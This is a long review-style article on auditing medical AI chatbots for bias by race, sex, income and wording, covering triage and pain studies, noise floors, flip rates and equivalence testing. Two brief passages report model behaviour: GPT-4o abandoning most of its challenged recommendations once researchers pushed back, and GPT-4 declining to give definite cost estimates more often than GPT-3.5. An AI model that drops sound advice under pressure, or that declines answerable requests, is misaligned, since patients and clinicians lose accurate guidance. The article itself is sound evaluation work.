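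The researchers questioned GPT-4o about 40 cases in which it had recommended an assessment for a labelled patient but not for the reference patient. In 30 of them it cited the patient's identity, often arguing that such groups are vulnerable and that doctors overlook their mental health problems. It withdrew the recommendation in 24 of the 40 cases after the researchers challenged it. These responses suggest overgeneralised caution more than hostility.

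Omar and colleagues' figures suggest that a model's developer might affect its bias, although they concluded that its size and whether it was open or proprietary did not. The two Qwen models had mental health scores of 25.0% and 21.7%, while the two Llama models scored 6.5% and 8.7% and the two Phi models 7.5% and 9.5%. The two Gemma models fit this pattern less well, at 2.2% and 11.4%. With two models per family this is only a hint, but it is a reason not to assume that a result for one company's chatbot applies to another's.

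Members of the same team have since used the method in medical specialties. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, applied it to simulated patients at a gastroenterology clinic. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, wrote 100 emergency cases, tested each in a neutral form and with 33 descriptors, and collected just over two million answers. In the dizziness cases, models referred homeless patients for mental health care less often, the reverse of the earlier finding. An evaluator therefore can't predict the direction of this effect from a study of different complaints.

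### Tests of triage by sex, income and race

Several tests from 2026 examine triage more closely, and sex makes a clearer difference in them than it did in the preprint. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) swapped the patient's gender in emergency cases and set 5% in advance as the highest acceptable flip rate. All five models exceeded it, and two under-triaged women more often than men. Young and Matthews report flip rates of 9.9% to 43.8% for what appears to be the same audit. Some of those flips would have happened on a re-run with nothing changed, but the difference in under-triage is harder to attribute to chance because random changes should affect men and women equally.

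*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) attributes one such gap to the diagnoses the models suggested. Given identical neurological symptoms that pointed to raised pressure in the skull, three recent models sent young women to the emergency room less often than young men, though the gap disappeared in patients aged 65. For young women, the models tended to suggest idiopathic intracranial hypertension, in which the pressure rises without a known cause, and then treated the case as less urgent. For men, they suggested a more general pressure problem and advised emergency care.

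The condition is more common in young women, so the models had learned a true fact. But the symptoms needed urgent examination whatever their most likely cause, because a doctor had to rule out dangerous ones. The patient's sex could reasonably change the order of the possible diagnoses without changing the advice to go to hospital. A tester who records only the final recommendation will detect the gap but not its cause, so the diagnosis is worth recording too.

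Newer evidence suggests that models adjust their advice for a patient's income to compensate for poor access to care. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini Flash model all changed their urgency ratings when the prompt stated the patient's socioeconomic status. The paper calls the direction of the change protective and attributes it to assumptions about access, presumably that a poorer patient has no regular doctor to call and should go to the emergency room sooner. Whether this is bias depends on whether the assumption is true of the patient, which a chatbot could check by asking.

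The same experiment also replaced the stated status with a US ZIP code, from which a model could infer wealth. Only Gemini Flash responded reliably to the ZIP code. An identity-swap test that uses explicit labels may therefore find effects that don't occur with the indirect clues in ordinary conversations, or miss effects that occur only with those clues.

SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an experiment in which Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang found that a patient's stated race consistently changed how urgent AI models rated the case. They tested teams of models that discuss a case before deciding, a design that developers increasingly use for complex tasks. Combining five open models with four ways of arranging the discussion gave them 20 kinds of team. The researchers took 120 real emergency visits to a Boston hospital and wrote five versions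 of each, four that described the patient as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian and one that didn't state a race. The teams rated the Black patients as more urgent in 57 of 60 runs and showed no difference in the other three.

A result this one-sided would be almost impossible by chance if race had no effect. But it shows only that the direction was consistent, because a tiny shift in every run would produce the same count as a large one. The example in SmarterArticles compares "a 47-year-old Black male" with "a 47-year-old male", so part of the effect may come from mentioning race at all.

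Telling a model to ignore identity doesn't guarantee that it will. Aljohani and colleagues instructed ten open models to judge children's cases on clinical severity alone and to disregard a list of other facts, including race, language, insurance and housing. Adding one of these facts still changed 16.02% of the answers of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Nearly all of these changes were by a single triage level (the average change was 0.1706 levels, counting unchanged answers as zero). Larger models and models trained on medical text weren't consistently steadier. The steadiest model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had trained further on triage cases, changed 5.27% of its answers.

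Some of the added facts in that study, such as a recent hospital stay for a related complaint, could reasonably raise a doctor's concern. The researchers had told the models to disregard these too, so the overall rate measures both bias and how well the models followed that instruction. The results for race, language and insurance matter most for judging unfairness.

### Checking the advice against what happened to patients

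Most identity-swap tests show that a label changed the answer but not which answer was right. A study in *npj Digital Medicine* by researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas came closer to showing which was right (UT Southwestern, *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases*, 2026). The researchers used emergency records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse (Alexander, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, 2026). They asked models which of the two should go first, then changed a single detail and asked again. They ran 221,556 of these tests.

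The patient who later deteriorated needed attention first, so knowing the outcome gives the test a reasonable correct answer. If adding "homeless" to that patient's record makes the model choose the other patient, the label has moved a patient in danger down the queue. A switch in the opposite direction accidentally helps the patient in danger, but a simple flip rate would count both changes as the same kind of error.

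This appears to be the experiment that Young and Matthews cite, in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in priority but race did not. Frequent visits and age also had harmful effects. Emergency staff may treat most of these labels, such as a psychiatric diagnosis, a drug problem or frequent visits, as a reason to doubt how ill the patient is. Medical records often contain that doubt, and a model could have learned it from them. Age differs because it is also a clinical risk factor, and a model that uses it reasonably on average will sometimes give a patient the wrong priority.

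The absence of a race effect here doesn't contradict the experiment with teams of models. Choosing between two patients is a different task from rating one, and a small rise in urgency ratings for Black patients need not push down the queue anyone who is about to deteriorate. Homelessness may still disadvantage Black patients indirectly in places where they are more likely to be homeless, and an evaluator who tests only race would miss this.

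Outcomes depend partly on the care that patients received, so a very sick patient whom doctors treated quickly may never have got worse. The pairs are therefore an imperfect guide to who needed help first, but they are much better than having no correct answer.

### Race and gender in ChatGPT Health

Patients mostly use finished products, which may behave differently from the models behind them. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it through the ordinary web page, starting two days after the launch.

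The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two forms, one with only symptoms and history and one that added results such as blood tests. They then wrote 16 versions of each of these 60 vignettes, varying the patient's race (Black or White), gender (man or woman), whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of transport. The chatbot answered each of the 960 versions in a new conversation. It had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours and going to the emergency department. Three physicians had decided the correct level of care beforehand.

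Neither race nor gender had a statistically significant effect. In cases that had one correct answer and needed care within 48 hours, the chatbot under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 answers (17.0%) and White patients in 16 of 112 (14.3%). The counts for women and men were also 19 and 16. In borderline cases, for which physicians accepted either of two neighbouring triage levels, the recommendation shifted for 7.1% of Black and 9.6% of White patients, and for 9.2% of women and 7.5% of men.

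These numbers can't show that ChatGPT Health treats patients equally. The data are compatible with anything from 8 percentage points less under-triage for Black patients to 14 points more, and a real gap of 14 points would be serious. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this range is too wide for firm conclusions, but they also go further than the evidence when they write that the product showed "resistance" to biases found in general models.

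According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 33 of the 35 under-triaged answers in the comparison of Black and White patients came from two emergencies, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The chatbot under-triaged the asthma case in 28 of 32 answers, which left little room for the error rate to rise with a patient's race. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the one diabetes scenario.

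In the version of that scenario with blood results, the chatbot under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight White patients. If five errors fell at random among 16 answers, a split at least this uneven would occur about 28% of the time. The result therefore does not establish a racial difference, but it is a reason to run the case a few hundred more times.

The prompts also stated race only for Black patients and called White patients "a man" or "a woman", so the test couldn't separate the effect of being Black from the effect of stating any race. The system ran on a small model, recorded in the study log as GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI may since have replaced.

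The same experiment did find that, in borderline cases, a reassuring remark from friends or family raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. The experiment could therefore detect an effect that large, and race and gender probably didn't have one in those cases. In 52% of its answers about clear emergencies, the chatbot also recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. For a patient with severe asthma, this general failure was more dangerous than any racial difference the study could have missed.

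### What reviews of the evidence conclude

In their study of pain, Young and Matthews review the earlier audits and judge that they largely agree in finding bias but measure different things. The audits include Omiye and colleagues' test of debunked racial claims and an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 projected higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. Both used models from 2023 or earlier. In 2024, Omar and colleagues drew on their own systematic review of the field to note that large studies were still scarce, particularly on gender identity, income and sexual orientation. Their experiment filled part of that gap, but with models that are now two years old.

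Agreement that bias exists is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A study that tests dozens of labels with several questions and models has many chances to find at least one difference, and a review that records only "bias found" treats a difference of two percentage points the same as one of thirty. It also leaves out the direction of the difference. Homeless patients got more mental health recommendations in one large experiment and fewer in another, and both results would count as evidence of bias. A hospital choosing a chatbot can best use a review as a list of labels and questions to test on the system it intends to buy.

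## Telling bias from chance variation

Because chatbots pick their words partly at random, some answers in an identity-swap test would change even if the patient's identity stayed the same. An evaluator needs to know how many answers would change this way before attributing any of the changes to bias.

### How often answers change by themselves

The flip rate is the share of paired answers that differ when one thing in the prompt changes, such as the patient's race. The noise floor is the share that differ when the tester runs the identical prompt again. If a model's answers differ in 12 of 100 pairs when the race changes and in 11 of 100 when the prompt stays the same, most of the 12 differences are probably due to chance.

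Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, tested models that make a series of decisions about an emergency patient. They measured the noise floor, which is how much the decisions vary when nothing in the case changes, by running 16 invented cases ten times each. Their main model, listed as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave conflicting decisions in 8.7% of pairs of runs of the same case. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care, but 17.9% for whether to be cautious with controlled drugs such as opioids. The prompt didn't say when to be cautious, so the model may have interpreted the question differently each time.

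Across six models, the noise floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size had the lowest and the highest floors, so an evaluator can't guess the floor from a model's size and has to measure it on the system under test. Without that measurement, a flip rate such as the 20.3% that Purkayastha and colleagues found on medical exam questions is hard to interpret, because it could be all noise in one model and almost entirely a real effect in another.

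Testers can reduce the noise by making a model always choose its most likely next token. This eliminated the noise in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model they accessed over the internet still gave contradictory answers in 2.3% of pairs. Taking the majority of five answers removed 39% of the noise in their main model. Evaluators should still test the settings that patients will get, because a version with less noise is in effect a different system.

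### Why the direction of the changes matters

A flip rate no higher than the noise floor doesn't prove that a model is fair. Suppose a model recommends admission with probability *p* for a White patient and *q* for a Black patient with the same symptoms. Two answers about the White patient differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is the noise floor for that patient, and the same formula with *q* gives the floor for the Black patient. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected flip rate between the two patients is:

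flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (*q* − *p*)²

If *p* is 50% and *q* is 60%, the noise floors are 50% and 48%, which average 49%. The expected flip rate is 50%. The model admits Black patients 10 percentage points more often than White patients, yet the flip rate is only one percentage point above the average noise floor.

Counting the flips in each direction works better. In this example, 100 pairs would contain about 30 in which the model admits only the Black patient and 20 in which it admits only the White patient. If race had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 20% of the time, so 100 pairs aren't enough to tell bias from chance. With 1,000 pairs, the split would be about 300 to 200, which would almost never happen by chance.

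In the largest positive study, Omar and colleagues re-ran 100 of their emergency cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions. But as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out, the overall share of each answer can stay stable while many individual answers flip. Omar and colleagues' main results compare averages between groups, so this problem is less serious than it would be if they relied on flip rates.

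### Pairing, sample size and correction

Pairing means comparing a model's ratings of two patients within each case before averaging over cases. Suppose a model rates the pain in three cases at 4, 6 and 9 for a White patient, and at 5, 7 and 10 for a Black patient. The cases vary so much that the averages, 6.3 and 7.3, could easily differ this much by chance. Subtracting within each case gives a difference of one point every time, which is much more informative.

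Some systems also let the tester run both versions of a case with the same seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. But Young and Matthews found that this didn't help in half of the 22 set-ups that accepted a seed, including all those in which the model reasoned at length before answering.

The smallest difference that a paired test can reliably detect is:

2.80 × *s* / √*n*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the paired differences (how much they vary) and *n* is the number of independent pairs. The factor 2.80 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% significance threshold. If differences in pain ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and there are 50 cases, the smallest detectable difference is 2.80 × 0.3 / √50, or about 0.12 points. Halving that difference requires four times as many cases. Repeating the same cases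 helps less than adding new ones, because repeated answers about one broken leg are weak evidence of how the model responds to a migraine case.

A test's p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if identity had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. But someone who runs 20 independent tests on a fair model has a 64% chance of at least one significant result, so a study with many tests needs to correct for multiple comparisons. Holm's method multiplies the smallest of seven p-values by seven, the next by six, and so on. In one of Young and Matthews's tests, the model Gemma 3 rated Hispanic women's pain 0.12 points higher than White men's. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.103 after.

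When researchers run a very large number of tests, they often control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the findings they report. The usual method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a threshold for each, starting at 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If only one result stood out among 1,386 tests, it would need a p-value below about 0.00004.

A study that fails to find a difference hasn't shown that there is none. Showing that requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin set as unimportant. In the usual version, the entire 90% confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, must lie inside the margin. If the margin is one point in either direction, a range from −0.1 to +0.3 passes and a range from −0.4 to +1.3 fails. In a large study, a small difference can be statistically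 significant and still pass.

### Seventeen models and 56 pain cases

Young and Matthews used all of these methods in their November 2026 audit of pain care. They started with four small open models and six cases of acute pain, including a kidney stone and a broken thigh bone. An AI model drafted the cases, and no clinician reviewed them.

In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models mostly copied it. Two of the four copied it in every answer. A test built on such cases would find no bias because the models would be repeating the rating instead of assessing the pain. The researchers therefore replaced the rating with observed behaviour, such as pacing or moaning.

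Each case had eight versions, covering White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women, with the White man as the reference patient. One set of prompts stated the patient's race and sex, while another gave only a name, such as Lakisha Washington or Greg Baker. The models rated the pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller.

The second part of the audit added the 50 open-question cases from Q-Pain, which a clinical expert wrote, and extended the test to 17 models in 24 configurations, each being one model at one setting, such as with reasoning switched on. The models gave 58,080 answers. For the Q-Pain cases, the answers also included whether to offer an opioid and at which of two doses.

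The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini gave a different answer on the Q-Pain cases when the prompt stated race and sex.

| Answer | Identical prompt run again (noise floor) | White man replaced by another patient (flip rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 10.5% | 11.3% |
| Whether to offer an opioid | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Whether to give the high dose | 5.7% | 6.3% |

Changing the patient had almost the same effect as asking the same question again. This was typical of the configurations tested on Q-Pain, where the flip rate exceeded the noise floor by a median of half a percentage point and never by more than 4.2 points.

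None of the 1,386 comparisons with the White man was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing across the whole study. Before correction, 25 had p-values below 0.05. About 69 would be expected by chance if the tests were independent. They weren't, because each group's results depended on the same answers about White men.

Six differences remained significant after the milder correction within a single configuration, and all of them favoured Black patients. Three models rated a Black patient's pain 0.15 to 0.17 points higher than the White man's. One of these models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also offered opioids to Black men and women about ten percentage points more often than to White men when reasoning was on. DeepSeek produced four of the six results, so they are weaker evidence than six separate findings would be. The clinical expert would have offered an opioid in all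 50 cases, so if DeepSeek's difference is real, it probably offered opioids to White men too rarely.

The evidence of equal treatment is much stronger for pain ratings than for opioids. Every difference in ratings passed an equivalence test with a margin of one point, which is half the change that doctors usually consider important to a patient. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 also passed with a margin of a quarter of a point. For opioids, 9 of 238 differences in offers and 16 of 238 in high doses failed with a margin of ten percentage points. A gap that large would mean that one patient in ten gets a different decision because of race or sex. With a margin of five points, 68 differences in offers and 120 in high doses failed. On the six original cases, the test could not rule out gaps of about 20 points for the four small models.

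Recommendations varied far more between models than between patient identities. Given the same Q-Pain cases, one small model recommended the high dose for 6% of White men and another for 93%. Even two copies of Gemma 3, one running locally in compressed form and one reached through a commercial service, differed by about 25 percentage points. Both copies treated all eight identities much alike, so a model can be consistent across groups and still give questionable advice to everyone.

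Some features of the audit made bias harder to find. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain offered an opioid to at least 95% of White men, which left little room for any other group to be offered one more often. The expert's answer was always an opioid, so the cases couldn't show whether a model offers opioids to one group when it shouldn't. The models answered in a short fixed format, which may hide differences that would appear in a conversation. Most of the models were small or cheap, and the three proprietary ones (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are all from their developers' less expensive ranges.

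### Earlier tests of pain care

An unrelated team, Young, Enichen and colleagues (2024), had already reported a null result with larger models in *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations*. They used 40 real hospital cases of back pain, abdominal pain, headache, and muscle or joint pain. According to Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*, they removed every reference to race and sex, then paired each case with every combination of six racial groups and two sexes to make 480 versions. Neither race nor sex affected GPT-4's or Gemini's pain ratings or the choice, timing and dose of the opioids they recommended.

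The earlier study used real cases, which is an advantage over invented ones. But Young and Matthews point out that it didn't measure how much the answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, or use the same random seed for the answers it compared, and that the size of difference it could have detected is unknown. Mass General Brigham quotes two of its researchers as saying that race and sex "do not affect recommendations", which is too strong a claim without an equivalence test.

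Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, gave GPT-4 and Gemini Pro the same task that Hoffman and colleagues had given medical trainees. Overall, pain ratings didn't differ significantly by race. Gemini Pro endorsed 24% of the false statements about racial biology, the trainees 12% and GPT-4 9%. Raters who endorsed more of these statements were less likely to give Black patients a high rating, but this analysis pooled the humans with the models and was very imprecise (odds ratio 0.09, range 0.01 to 0.64), so it is weak evidence about either model.

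Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's news release *All Too Human* (2024) reports that both AI and human raters underrated Black patients' pain "across the board". The paper's overall comparison doesn't support that, so whether a reader counts the study as positive or null would depend on whether they saw only the release or only that comparison.

### Names and labels can give different results

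A tester can state a patient's race or suggest it with a name, and the choice can change the conclusion about bias. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues compared four ways of signalling that a user was Black or White: a label, a first name, a dialect and a history of earlier chats. They sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. Some prompts described a symptom and asked whether to see a doctor, and the rest asked for legal or salary advice.

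Three models and three kinds of advice made nine combinations to check for racial bias. In eight of them, at least two signals gave clearly opposite results, one favouring Black users and the other White users. Only one combination was an exception, so the eight must include health advice from at least two of the three models. A test with one signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of racial bias in 32.4% of cases. But with so many prompts, even very small differences can be statistically clear, so some of these reversals may have little practical importance.

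One reason for the disagreement is that models don't always detect the signal. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from a label, but only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from a name, depending on the list of names. A test that uses only names may therefore find no bias because the model rarely connects the name with a race. Labels may also hide bias by making the model respond more carefully, but *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six signals and found more bias with highly explicit ones than with subtler ones.

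An apparent difference between groups can also come from a single name. In Young and Matthews's study, Gemma 3 rated pain slightly higher for all seven other groups than for White men. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker, which had an average rating of 7.67. The other, Todd Walsh, averaged 7.77, in line with the other groups. The researchers didn't formally test these small differences, but if Greg Baker had been the only White male name, they might have reported a bias in favour of minorities. Using several names per group guards against this.

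### When the test itself changes the answer

The order of patients in a list can matter about as much as their names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked a finding from charitable aid, where models had favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking several together. They fixed their main test before collecting data and extended the question to hiring, lending and medical triage. Five models answered 40,726 requests about people who differed only in name.

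The reversal didn't appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In triage, the models' priority ratings for patients with Black and White names differed by 0.003 points on a five-point scale, and the data rule out a gap of more than about 0.02. The triage rankings were less precise and could reliably detect only shifts of about a quarter of a place or more in a list of four.

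Being listed first improved ranking by 0.11 places across the three fields, about twice the largest effect of race or gender. The estimates are too uncertain to conclude that order mattered more. Still, an evaluator who asks a chatbot to choose between patients should vary which patient is listed first.

The researchers also tested whether their method could detect bias by adding artificial disparities to the triage rankings. The method measured an added gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but couldn't distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. Such a check helps interpret any null result, because a test can't rule out bias that it is unable to detect.

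Correcting for chance won't reveal flaws in how a test was constructed. In a side experiment on hiring, new wording seemed to lower the scores of applicants with Black names by 0.32 points. The researchers then found that these names were on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect was −0.01.

### Whether the null results contradict the positive ones

Most of the null results are compatible with the studies that found bias, partly because the tasks were different. The largest effect in Omar and colleagues' experiment concerned mental health assessments, which the pain audits didn't test. Young and Matthews varied only race and sex, whereas some of the strongest effects elsewhere involved homelessness, income or sexual orientation. They found large gender flip rates in their triage audit, EQUITRIAGE, so their null result on pain doesn't show that their methods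 can't detect bias.

Sample size explains some of the remaining disagreement. Omar and colleagues found 15 to 18 additional urgent ratings per 1,000 patients for several groups. Young and Matthews could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 35 opioid offers per 1,000 for GPT-4.1 mini and about 87 for DeepSeek with reasoning on, so they could have missed a bias as small as the one in urgency.

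A larger study of pain care did find differences. In *Socio-Demographic Gaps in Pain Management Guided by Large Language Models*, Leyfman reports that ten models assessed 1,000 acute pain cases in 34 versions each. They often recommended more opioids for Black, unhoused and LGBTQIA+ patients, and fewer for poor and unemployed ones. The study had 20 times as many cases as Q-Pain, so it could detect differences about 4.5 times smaller if the answers varied by a similar amount. Its result for Black patients is also in the same direction as the six differences that survived within Young and Matthews's configurations. The two audits therefore differ less in the direction of any racial effect than in whether it was large enough to detect.

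The positive findings remain after correction for multiple tests, including Omar and colleagues' main patterns and those in gastroenterology. Levartovsky and colleagues collected 136,000 answers from ten models and found that the odds of a recommended mental health assessment were 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients as for the control group. If the models recommended an assessment in 20% of answers for the control group, they would recommend one in about 29% for the Black unhoused patients, a difference that a clinic would notice.

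Some corrected results, however, are too small to matter much. The Chinese models in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* agreed slightly more with statements about pain treatment when the patient was male. In one case, the average scores were 4.25 and 4.12, and a difference of 0.13 points on an agreement scale seems unlikely to change anyone's care.

The results on race in triage are harder to reconcile. In one experiment, teams of models rated Black patients as more urgent in 57 of 60 runs, but Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no difference. The first experiment stated the patient's race and the second indicated it with names, which may fully explain the conflict. Testing this would require an experiment that gives both signals to the same models on the same cases.

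### How far the results apply to newer models

There is some evidence that newer models are less biased in pain care. GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed significant differences by race and gender on the Q-Pain cases. When Young and Matthews gave newer models largely the same cases, no difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. When the prompt stated race, 15 of 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain higher than White patients', but the median gap was only 0.03 points. The two experiments used different prompts and statistics, so their results aren't directly comparable.

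Progress elsewhere has been uneven. *Unmasking and Quantifying Racial Bias of Large Language Models* found that GPT-4's predictions of medical costs were more balanced by race than GPT-3.5's, but its predictions of hospital stays showed a pattern similar to GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 also declined to give a definite cost in 29% of answers, compared with 16% for GPT-3.5, and a model that avoids answering has fewer chances to show a bias. The date of a model does not explain every disagreement between studies, since several triage audits from 2026 found differences by sex or income in recent models.

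Vohra and Ravikiran tested the most advanced models in these audits, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading public models of December 2026. The developers of these newer models may have reduced the biases found in earlier systems, but equal treatment by a small model in a short pain questionnaire is little evidence of that.

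A hospital that wants to use one of these models can run the test itself. Young and Matthews paid $2.98 for the 3,120 answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, so the same test would cost about $60 even with a model 20 times as expensive.

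## Testing whether wording and language change the advice

People who ask a chatbot about a symptom rarely state their race, income or education, but their writing often contains clues to them. Spelling, tone, dialect, medical vocabulary and choice of language differ between groups. A chatbot can therefore give some groups worse advice even when the prompt includes no demographic details. An ordinary identity-swap test will miss this because it changes the patient's stated identity but not the wording.

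### How wording can cause unequal advice

A model may handle some wording less well than other wording. "I'm always thirsty and I pee all the time" and "polydipsia and polyuria" describe the same symptoms of diabetes, but a textbook is more likely to contain the medical terms. Patients very often use plain descriptions. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice, cites a 2006 report in which 36% of American adults had basic or lower health literacy.

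A model may also infer something about the patient from the wording and adjust its advice. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, removed the signs of gender from patient messages and asked four models to guess each patient's gender. The best model was right only 55% of the time, but the advice still differed between patients a model had labelled female and those it had labelled male. In one set of cancer cases, GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the patients it had labelled female. The guess may not have caused the difference, though. If GPT-4 associates serious illness with men, the severity of a case would explain both the guess and the urgent advice.

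### Rewriting a case without changing its medical content

To test for these effects, an evaluator copies a patient's message several times and changes one feature of the wording in each copy. A rule-based program is enough to change surface features. In the 2025 study, one rule imitated typos by inserting or replacing a letter at 3% of positions, and another added one to three spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions. Other rules turned full stops into exclamation marks or put the whole text in capitals or lower case. The typos and extra spaces were meant to represent the writing of patients with limited English or little experience with computers, but the researchers didn't collect messages from such patients.

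Changing a message's tone takes a human writer or an LLM. The researchers used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to rewrite messages in more colourful or more uncertain language. In one message, a cancer patient asked about a new rash. The colourful version began with "Oh god", and the uncertain version added "I think", "perhaps" and "maybe".

Such rewrites can easily change the medical content too. "I have chest pain" and "I think I might have a bit of chest pain" differ in severity and certainty, and a doctor could reasonably respond to them differently. Several precautions reduce this risk:

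- Exclude cases in which the change matters medically. Before altering gender, the researchers removed cases such as ovarian and prostate cancer, which left 61 of 100 cancer cases and 147 of 175 posts from a medical forum on Reddit.
- Change only the patient's own message, and leave the recorded diagnoses, drugs and test results alone.
- Ask a clinician to list the symptoms in each version, with their severity and duration, and discard pairs whose lists differ.
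- Ask several physicians for their own advice on each version, and don't show anyone two versions of the same case.

### Typos, extra spaces and tone

The 2025 study tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med on the 61 cancer cases and 147 Reddit posts. Each model wrote an open-ended reply to the patient. The researchers then used Llama 3 8B to label whether each reply advised self-care at home, a visit to a clinician, or a test or other medical resource. They ran every version three times and subtracted the noise floor.

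The table gives the results for self-care, in percentage points above the noise floor. A change counts as wrong if clinicians thought the patient needed more than self-care.

| Rewrite | Any change in advice | Change towards self-care | Wrong change towards self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.93 | 6.52 | 5.90 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.78 | 3.01 | 2.27 |
| Gender swapped | 7.82 | 5.15 | 5.07 |
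| Gender removed | 7.38 | 3.07 | 3.28 |
| Typos | 7.01 | 0.96 | 1.79 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.77 | 3.54 | 3.05 |
| Extra spaces | 6.40 | 3.55 | 3.09 |
| All lower case | 5.97 | 5.16 | 4.57 |
| All capitals | 5.43 | 3.57 | 2.94 |
| Average given in the paper | 7.31 | 4.55 | 4.12 |

The paper reports that rewriting led to an average of about four more wrong recommendations of self-care per 100 cases, though the simple mean of the nine rows is 3.55. Colourful language had the largest effect, and every change except typos produced a significant shift towards self-care.

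MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in self-care suggestions. That is too high, because the 7.31 points include changes in both directions. The article also reports about 7 percent more errors for female patients but omits that this figure applies only to messages with extra spaces.

The paper does report a broader disadvantage for women. Most rewrites changed the advice on whether to visit a clinician more often for women than for men, and more often wrongly steered women away from a visit. Advice on self-care changed more often for men, but wrong changes towards self-care were more common for women. These comparisons rest on few cases because the researchers had reliable answers from clinicians for only 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts.

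An appendix repeats the experiment with the models' random choice of words switched off, but its figures are hard to interpret because the text treats the baseline rate of change as zero, while the table lists it as 24%. If the table is right, typos and extra spaces each added less than one percentage point on the self-care question, and swapping the gender added 8.5 points. The evidence that trivial formatting affects medical advice is therefore weaker than the main table suggests.

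The researchers also tested whether the models could still name the right diagnosis in 1,333 exam-style cases. Rewriting reduced accuracy by an average of 7.5 points when the models read the written case and by 7.6 points after a conversation with a simulated patient. These drops are almost the same, although the paper and MIT News both describe the problem as worse in conversation.

### Comparing models with physicians

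A change in a model's advice is easier to judge if physicians have read the same two versions of a case. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this purpose. It contains 6,232 scenarios, each a version of one of 1,954 cases. Ten physicians made 7,356 annotations, covering 2,454 of the scenarios. The majority answer of three physicians on the original case counted as correct.

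Five models answered yes-or-no questions about self-care, a visit, and tests or referrals. GPT-4o produced the rewrites and was told to add at most one or two emphatic or hedging words per sentence. It was also one of the models tested, which may have given it an advantage.

GPT-4o scored about the same as the physicians on the original cases (91.7% correct versus 90.5%), but its score fell by 10.11 percentage points when the cases were rewritten in a colourful tone. The physicians' score fell by about 5 points on the same two collections of cases. Part of the physicians' drop comes from the scoring method, because those who read the originals had also set the correct answers, while different physicians read the rewrites.

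The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where most physicians gave the same advice for both versions. This excluded 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the rewrite and the question. The table shows how accuracy changed in the remaining cases, averaged over two gender changes (swapped or removed) and two tone changes (colourful or uncertain).

| | Accuracy on all original cases | Self-care | Visit | Tests or referrals | Average change |
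|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.9% | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 | −13.0 |
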